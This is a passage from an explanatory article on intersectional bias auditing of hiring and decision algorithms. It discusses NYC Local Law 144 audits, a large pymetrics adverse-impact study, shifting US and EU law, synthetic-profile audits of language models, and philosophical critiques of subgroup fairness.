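If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can miss a serious disparity. For example, if an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, a group could have a typical scoring rate of 50% but get no interviews.

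The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

The city's first worked example has 2,571 applicants of known race and sex. These are three of its 14 subgroups, with the z statistic added for a comparison with white men, the most selected subgroup:

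| Subgroup | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 (52.2%) | 1.00 | |
| Black men | 226 | 95 (42.0%) | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 (41.2%) | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Native American women are the only subgroup with a ratio below 0.8, but the evidence for a disparity is much stronger for Black men, whom a check for ratios below 0.8 would miss. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, their ratio would have been 0.90.

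The example also contains a mistake. The race table lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, but the subgroup table lists 172 of 395. The 13 additional applicants in the race table can't account for 32 additional selections. Using the subgroup figures would lower the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to about 0.84.

### Who can drop out of the audit?

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the auditor could omit the ratios for Native American women, Native American men, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, including the only ratio below 0.8.

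The city's census table indicates who is most exposed to this exclusion. Women of two or more races are 1.83% of residents, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women are 0.02%. If 10,000 applicants had the same make-up as the city, 183 would be women of two or more races and two would be Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women. An impact ratio for two people would be nearly meaningless, but 183 people are enough to measure a selection rate near 50% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With 100,000 applicants, there would be 1,830 women of two or more races and the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, but the auditor could still exclude their category.

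The cut-off depends on a group's share of the data, but precision depends on the number of people in the group. In the city's second example, with 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, the impact ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores. A minimum number of people would be a better criterion than a minimum share.

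When an auditor leaves out a category's ratio, the published summary must still include the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. A reader can then calculate the ratio, but someone who reads only the list of ratios will miss the group.

### Do employers comply?

The city announced that it would enforce the law from 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. Few employers seem to have published audits. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

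The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight is exempt, and outsiders can't easily check that claim. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as evidence that the law has had limited effect.

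In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Employers' published audits are also unlikely to be representative, because an employer with a poor result has the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply.

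### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues had much better access than outside auditors usually get, because pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database, then uses it to decide which applicants to recommend. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection, because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all.

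Across all positions combined, Black applicants had the lowest selection rate among the four largest racial groups, at 52.5%, and white applicants had the highest, at 58.3%. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and every other racial group also passed. The researchers then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

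| Group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The researchers corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants may be false alarms. They point out that the uncorrected figures may matter as much in law, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

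Combining positions hides disparities, just as combining subgroups does. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones for warehouse work, but 30 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones for finance. In total it recommends 110 people of each race, a ratio of 1, although the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.5. Even grouping similar jobs concealed most of the adverse impact the researchers found. For computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact after correction.

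This matters for Local Law 144 because the city's first example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. An audit of pymetrics done that way could report that every racial group passed. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators measure adverse impact for each position.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but the study reports it as a share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

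These 82 positions account for so many applications partly because a gap is easier to detect in a large sample. They averaged about 490 applications from Black people, compared with 200 across all the positions tested. Jobs with few applicants may have disparities just as large that the test can't detect.

### Small positions and missing labels

The researchers tested only positions for which at least 30 applicants reported their race. As they describe it, this minimum counts applicants of every race, so a position could qualify with very few Black applicants. Suppose 20 white and 10 Black people apply, and the model recommends 12 of the white applicants and 3 of the Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.5, but the gap is not statistically significant. Even before the correction for multiple tests, z would exceed 1.96 only if the model recommended 2 or fewer of the Black applicants.

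Race labels were missing for about 60% of applicants, which, combined with the minimum number of race reports per position, removed about half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm because the figures leave out affected people who didn't report their race and positions with too few reports. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but missing labels could bias the percentages in either direction.

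### What happens when race and gender are combined?

The study's headline results concern race alone, but an appendix gives results for gender and for eight combinations of race and gender. These are some of them, after correction for multiple tests:

| Group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
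|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 55.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All men | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. An auditor who checked only gender would find almost no adverse impact on women. One who checked only race would find a problem but underestimate it for Black women, because the corresponding figure for all Black applicants was 25.9%.

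The models selected Black women at a slightly higher rate overall than Black men, and a slightly smaller share of positions had adverse impact on Black women. The researchers conclude that the disparities resemble those for race, whatever the applicant's gender.

Part of the increase from 25.9% also comes from the method. Dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest measured rate, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios. The appendix is good evidence that checking gender alone misses a large problem, but weaker evidence for the problem's exact size.

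### How far the findings go

pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it, and outside researchers in a study that the company funded found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained to avoid adverse impact. The new results show that such efforts don't always work for the people who actually apply. One possible reason is that the applicants for a job differ from the people whose data the company used to adjust the model.

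Adverse impact alone doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't judge how well the models predict performance or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also don't know whom the employers hired. The data end in 2022 and come from a vendor that uses games, so the results may not apply to software that reads CVs. Many applicants weren't in the United States, where the four-fifths rule applies. Only 16% reported living there, though more than half gave no country.

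The study also tested whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, which bears on Wang and colleagues' worry about harm that builds up across many systems. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. That is only about 21 people, but the pattern held for other numbers of applications.

One cause is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a weak performance can also hurt their applications to other employers. In a few cases, employers also shared the same model. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

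### US law is moving in two directions

In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC explained how disparate-impact rules might apply to AI under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

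Federal agencies have followed the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds (Federal Register, 2025). The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. People who sue must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then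 announced that it had removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency projected that it would finish in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

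Disparate impact would still be illegal if the guidelines were rescinded, because Congress wrote the ban into Title VII in 1991. Workers and state agencies can still sue even if the federal government won't. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law, though employers will probably use its arguments in court. An employer that stops measuring impact ratios would still be liable for a disparity and less likely to discover it before a plaintiff does.

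The changes could also affect New York's audits. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the EEOC wants to abolish the yearly reports in which large employers list their staff by race and sex. Local Law 144 takes its categories from one of those reports, the EEO-1, so the city might have to define its own categories.

Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied state employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations don't require a bias audit, but courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested only race and sex separately could therefore have a weaker defence against a claim by Black women.

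### The European Union's permission to use sensitive data

In Europe, data protection law restricts auditors' use of information on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software. They may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

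This permission to use data doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, so labels may still be missing for many applicants. The condition about synthetic data should be easiest to meet for small subgroups, since synthetic records are least reliable where there are few real ones to learn from. The requirement to delete the data makes it harder to pool results over several years, which is one of the few ways to learn about a group with only a handful of applicants.

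Under the Act as passed, the duties for high-risk hiring systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so employers should check the current timetable.

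## Do generated test cases solve the small-group problem for language models?

A language model takes text as input, so an auditor who has too few real people in a group can write fictional cases. The auditor takes one résumé, loan application or patient history, makes copies that differ only in the identity they signal, and compares the model's answers. If nothing relevant differs between the copies, the answers should match, so the auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid the loan or done the job well. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the design to a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, in which fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

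Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women make up 0.02% of New York City's residents, so a random sample would need about five million people to include 1,000 of them. A program can write 1,000 résumés for fictional applicants from this group in minutes.

However, the method tests less than an ordinary audit does. It measures how a model's output changes when only a sign of identity changes, but real groups also differ in other ways. For example, the PREVENT equations for heart disease don't use race, so changing a patient's race would never change the prediction. Yet they underestimate the risk for Pacific Islanders.

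### Three early audits

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. They put names on 554 real résumés, using 20 first names for each of four groups, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each of 571 job descriptions. Each comparison had 27 tests, one for each of the three models in each of nine occupations. The table gives the share of tests in which the models significantly favoured one group's names.

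| Comparison | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men, women | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men, white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% |

An auditor who checked only sex would conclude that men's names had an advantage, although Black men's names did worst. But within each race, women's names won more often than men's. This is hard to reconcile with the men's overall lead, since every group had the same number of names.

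The race result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black ones in a large collection of text, which is roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the US. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been reacting to unfamiliar names rather than to race. That would still hurt real minority applicants, whose names tend to be rarer.

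Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a visa or making a job offer. Each question had a version for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 135 identities and 9,450 prompts. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression:

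log-odds of "yes" = baseline + age effect + gender effect + race effect + adjustments for each question

The adjustments let the baseline and the effects of identity vary between questions. Claude 2.0 treated women, non-binary people and non-white people more favourably than a 60-year-old white man, and older people less favourably. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, removed most of the difference.

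The prompts covered every intersection of the three axes, but the regression could only add up a separate effect for each one. Suppose a white man has a 50% chance of a "yes", and the effects on the log-odds are 0.5 for Black people and 0.4 for women. The regression then gives a Black woman of the same age log-odds of 0.9, or a 71% chance, even if her real chance is 40%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined intersectional effects and suggested adding interaction terms.

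An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, did separate the combinations of race and gender. They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned names, education and experience. Relative to white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. If those effects were additive, Black women would have scored 0.08 points lower than white men, but they scored 0.379 points higher.

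The gap between all Black and all white candidates was only 0.074 points. Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.156 points above white women, so the two gaps nearly cancelled out. These differences are small but could matter near a cut-off. If an employer considered only candidates with at least 80 points, about 35% would qualify. Compared with white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to qualify and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

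The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered five models. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most scored Black men below white men. But Gao and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no instead of a score, found that it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. The two studies also used different résumés and prompts, so it isn't clear why their results conflict.

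### What audits of newer models find

Gao and colleagues tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The researchers generated all four combinations of race and gender but reported results for race and gender separately. Opposite race gaps for men and women could therefore cancel out and go unnoticed, as nearly happened in An and colleagues' study.

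Two audits found no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. In one, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests contained job applications, loan applications or descriptions of emergency patients, and only names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the rankings to test whether they could detect them. They reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

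Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no significant differences in 1,386 comparisons of white men with seven other combinations of race and sex across 17 models. Ratings of patients' pain differed by less than a point on a 10-point scale. The evidence on treatment was weaker, since a first study of four models couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models and settings, the share of responses that gave a white man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

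Even when race affects a model's responses, it may not interact with gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which six models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black women and Black men gave nearly identical ratings (6.80 and 6.78 out of 10), the lowest of any race. The study found no significant interaction between race and gender, but it had only 120 responses per group.

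*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) finds interactions between identities, but less often than a common test suggests. That test flags a combination of identities if the model treats it less like a reference person than it treats either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference person on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from those for the reference person. The test flags this combination because 5 is more than both 3 and 4, even though there is no interaction.

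Rahul and colleagues instead fit a regression with only separate effects and measure how far each combination is from its prediction. To find out how large that distance could be by chance, they keep the predictions but randomly flip the signs of the errors, which preserves the separate effects and cancels any interaction. They flag a combination only if its distance, adjusted for group size, exceeds the largest distance in 95% of these artificial datasets. On separate test data with no interactions, the common test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations, and the new test flagged 0.09. When answers were whole numbers, as questionnaire answers usually are, the new test was less reliable and gave at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets.

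The researchers then had 14 models answer personality and mental health questions about 10,000 fictional Indians with varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The new test flagged an average of 22 combinations per model and the common test flagged 52, with only about nine flagged by both. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation were the most prominent. The flagged differences are in the traits that models attribute to people, so they don't establish that a model would treat anyone worse.

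Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions. GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each group and chose between two actions, such as booking childcare online or by text. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which choices differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. They could rewrite an unsuccessful scenario up to three times and didn't correct for the extra attempts. With four tries at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per scenario could be as high as 19%. But when they repeated 306 scenarios on two other models, the groups ranked in a similar order more than 92% of the time, so most of the differences are probably real.

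The atlas tests each identity separately and leaves combinations to future work. Combining its six races, three genders and five ideologies would make 90 groups, so each scenario would need 1,800 characters instead of the 120 needed for race alone.

### What does a name signal?

A name can suggest more than race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class, which their audit can't separate from race. Names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. The white men's names in Wilson and Caliskan's study include Wilbert and Spencer, and Wilbert probably suggests an older applicant. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's test applications, warns that its names don't isolate race for Hispanic people.

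Language models also split uncommon words into pieces before processing them. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) reports that 16 of 18 Black names and 12 of 14 Hispanic names were split, compared with 8 of 18 white names. A difference in results between Black and white names could therefore partly reflect this splitting. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight groups defined by race and gender. Using many names helps prevent one odd name from determining the result, but it doesn't help if most names in a group share the same problem.

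A name doesn't show that an applicant uses a wheelchair, and few names distinguish gay people from straight people. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes signalling identity by adding an award or a role in an organisation to the résumé instead. But an award is also a qualification, so the auditor should give the comparison résumé an equally impressive one that doesn't signal the same identity.

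An auditor can avoid these problems by stating the identity outright, but the model may respond differently to a stated identity than to a name. In Tamkin and colleagues' study, the advantages for women and people of other races were much smaller when names signalled identity, and the advantage for Black people was no longer significant.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of cue (names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels) using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It measured how each cue changed a model's answers from question to question. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when both were signalled by the same type of cue, but the changes for users of one race had a correlation of only 0.66 across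 different types. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signalled. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

A model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The models had also ranked all four applicants equally every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, only 2% of the answers identified it.

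### Many answers, few cases

A program can produce a million prompts from a dozen résumés, but those prompts aren't a million independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a model's gap between two groups has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across résumés. With 12 résumés, the standard error of the average gap can't fall below 5/√12, or about 1.4 points, however many names the auditor tries on each. With 500 résumés, the minimum is about 0.2 points.

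Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 base applications for each kind of decision, combined with 40 names. Young and Matthews's first study used six patient cases, which may be why its estimates for opioids were imprecise. Gao and colleagues had 6,006 job advertisements with four pairs of candidates each. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements to keep related pairs together, but this method hardly changed their conclusions because they had so many advertisements.

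Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models used as clinical agents chose a different action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated trials. If a model changes 10% of its decisions when an auditor swaps a man's name for a woman's, it may change at least as many when the auditor repeats the prompt with the man's name. Young and Matthews recommend publishing the rate of change on repeated prompts, or "noise floor", with the results.

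### Choosing among millions of combinations

Ten identity axes with five values each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, full combinations. Testing each one on 12 résumés would take 117 million requests, almost 3,000 times as many as Vohra and Ravikiran made.

Auditors usually test far fewer identity groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two combinations from an existing benchmark, race with class and race with gender. *Invisible Influences* (2026) uses six fixed personas. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) crosses three genders with five categories that it calls races. One of these is "Muslim", so there is no category for a Black Muslim woman.

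Rahul and colleagues tested pairs of identities. Ten axes with five values each give 1,125 pairs and 15,000 combinations of three, so testing every pair is feasible. But even with 10,000 generated people, 47 pairs of caste and class had fewer than 50 members, too few for their main test. They could fill this gap by writing more cases, which real-world auditors can't do. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 models.

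Testing pairs of identities can still miss unfairness, as testing one identity at a time can. Suppose three yes-or-no traits define eight equally sized groups, and a model accepts everyone with one or three of the traits and rejects everyone else. Every pair of identities has an acceptance rate of 50%, but the model rejects everyone in four of the eight groups.

Some generated identity combinations make no sense. Rahul and colleagues kept contradictory ones, such as a man described as a lesbian, and warned that a model may be reacting to the contradiction. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to reject texts with impossible combinations. This saves effort, but a filter that is too strict could also reject combinations that describe real people.

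Asking the public what to investigate has its own risks. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 Americans pairs of biased scenarios and asked which scenario in each pair deserved review more. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Overall, participants gave scenarios about gender identity the lowest priority. Some found the stereotypes of non-binary people believable, though the study doesn't establish whether that explains the ranking.

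### What developers publish

In Tamkin and colleagues' study, Anthropic audited its own model. The study gives separate results for age, gender and race, and compares explicit labels with names. It leaves out religion, income and health, as well as interactions between age, gender and race. Anthropic released the prompts, so outsiders can test for the missing interactions. But the study dates from 2023 and covers a model Anthropic has long since replaced, so it doesn't show what developers disclose now.

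A developer that tests combined identities should publish a result for each combination, along with the number of distinct cases and names, the type of cue, the noise floor and the smallest gap the test could detect.

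## Does dividing people into more groups capture intersectionality?

Many scholars see intersectionality as an account of how racism, sexism and other systems of power work together. In their view, a developer could publish a reliable result for every combination of identities and still not capture it. An audit table shows some of the effects of those systems, but a developer can equalise the numbers in it without changing the systems.

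Suppose benefits software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants for fraud each time officials run it, whatever subgroup they belong to. Officials run it every month on single mothers with dual nationality and once a year on everyone else. If the errors are independent, an honest single mother with dual nationality has a 22% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year, compared with 2% for other honest claimants. The software's error rate is the same for both groups, so the inequality comes from how often officials check each group.

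In 2019, it emerged that Dutch authorities had unfairly targeted 26,000 families over suspected childcare benefits fraud. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, 2025) note that the scandal hit people with dual nationality especially hard, and that the Dutch welfare system had long disregarded groups such as Black single mothers of Surinamese descent. They also ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care that face recognition errors were more evenly distributed if she had little chance to contest them.

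### Attributes and oppression

Most computer scientists who study intersectional fairness define it as equal statistics across subgroups. Kong (2022) objects in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that this definition concerns attributes such as race and gender, while intersectionality is mainly about oppression such as racism and sexism.

The face classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, and one likely cause is that the training data contained few photographs of them. Kong suggests that the workers who collected the images may have thought of white or male faces as typical, and that engineering teams made up mostly of white men didn't notice the gap. Many of the image collectors are also badly paid and risk losing access to the work if they don't follow instructions. A company can fix the product by adding photographs, but the same conditions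 will influence its next one.

Some harms can't appear in an audit table. Kong describes airport body scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female" before each scan. The software compares the passenger with a typical body of that sex, so it can mark a nonbinary person as a risk whichever button the operator presses. An auditor can't calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers if the data have no label for them.

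Kong also argues that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply for a PhD in philosophy. By one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a US doctorate in the subject. Admitting a third of each group means ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two of the Black women, or all three. With two, the impact ratio for white men would be 0.5, so a standard audit could flag an outcome that Kong regards as fair.

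The point about causes is hard to dispute, since equalising error rates doesn't explain or remove whatever produced the gap. The point about admissions depends on a more contested view of justice, which Kong takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young defined justice as the elimination of oppression and thought that theories about distributing benefits obscured the institutions that shape the distribution.

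### How fairness papers use the idea

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, studied how fairness researchers interpret intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 from AI conferences, journals and similar venues. They took six core ideas from a book on intersectionality by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, and wrote three or four questions about each, such as whether the authors mention power. They counted a paper as engaging with an idea if it answered at least one of its questions, even implicitly.

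| Core idea | What it asks of researchers | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Consider many interacting factors, including what communities need | 97% |
| Social inequality | Treat inequality as something with social and historical causes | 83% |
| Social justice | Use the research to advance justice | 83% |
| Relationality | Examine the links between social structures, researchers, technology and the people it affects | 60% |
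| Social context | Explain the setting of the work and how it influenced the research | 57% |
| Social power | Examine who makes the decisions and whom they affect | 53% |

Only 7% of the papers answered three or more of the questions about relationality. One paper addressed "intersectional fairness" by combining ethnicity and marital status into a single variable, "EthnicMarital". Ovalle and colleagues also criticise Foulds and colleagues' Bayesian model, which uses data from related groups, because it comes without an explanation of its social assumptions.

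Of the papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% engaged with power, compared with only two of the eight others (25%). Three people assessed 11 of the papers, but some of the other 19 may have had only one assessor. The low threshold for engagement also makes it look deeper than it was. One paper that met the threshold mentioned power only in its abstract.

The review is good evidence that researchers often say "intersectionality" when they mean comparing subgroups. It doesn't test whether papers that discuss power lead to fairer systems. Ovalle and colleagues say they don't reject subgroup fairness outright, but want researchers to combine it with an analysis of how the inequalities arose.

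### Where should the splitting stop?

Kong also argues that the subgroup approach leads to a dilemma:

1. Comparing only men with women, or Black people with white people, can hide harm to Black women, so an auditor should compare subgroups.
2. Black women differ in class, disability, sexuality and much else, so the same reasoning applies to them.
3. If the auditor keeps dividing, each group will eventually contain one person.
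4. If the auditor stops earlier, harm to narrower groups may go unnoticed, so the auditor needs a reason to stop there.
5. The fairness metric doesn't supply that reason, because an auditor can apply it to any division of people.

Dividing people into ever more groups quickly becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups, about three for every person in the United States. Parity also stops making sense when each group is one person. A single applicant's selection rate is either 0% or 100%, so equal rates would require the employer to accept or reject everyone. An employer could instead give every applicant the same chance in a lottery, but that would ignore their qualifications. Kong adds that a standard for comparing individuals no longer has any particular connection to racism or sexism.

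To show why it is hard to stop dividing groups earlier, Kong imagines a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions. The model favours Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities. The gap between these two groups could be as large as one that affects Asian women. To decide whether the gap is discrimination or coincidence, an auditor has to know how the company and the wider society have treated these groups. Kong calls an arbitrary choice of groups another form of fairness gerrymandering.

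An auditor could check only the groups that law or social theory identifies as sharing a disadvantage, which would probably distinguish Asian women from the West Coast graduates. But the law alone is an unreliable guide. Kong points out that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new, so an audit limited to protected traits would once have ignored gay and transgender people. Courts may also refuse to protect a combination of protected traits, as the trial court did in the General Motors case. Social theorists can recognise a disadvantage before legislators do, but they disagree, and they may not anticipate new kinds of harm from software. Theory is therefore more useful for deciding which groups to check first than for ruling out harm to the others.

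It is easier in practice to stop dividing groups when there is too little data to measure them. Kearns and colleagues, who coined the term "fairness gerrymandering", in effect do this by demanding less for small groups. But a group may be rare in a dataset because of the discrimination that the audit is meant to find, and a lower standard for it would violate what Himmelreich and colleagues call "minimal justice". The stopping point would also change whenever someone collected more data, even though nobody's claim to fair treatment had changed. It is better to keep a group with too little data on the list and call its result unresolved than to leave it out.

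Affected people may know about harms missing from every dataset, which is a reason to let them decide. But someone has to choose whom to ask, which brings back the original problem. Vethman and colleagues suggest that a team with women or queer people on its advisory panel should ask whether it has recruited only the most privileged among them. People may also disagree about priorities, as the Americans in Alexander and colleagues' survey did. A panel of people who had experienced the bias might agree more.

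None of these replies gives a stopping point that everyone would accept. But the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because no measurement justifies its own categories. A doctor can't learn from a thermometer which temperature counts as a fever. An auditor can choose groups using history, law and the views of those affected, publish the reasons, and revise the list when someone shows that it has missed a group. Because of the dilemma, though, the auditor can't present the list as a purely technical choice.

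### Three approaches to categories

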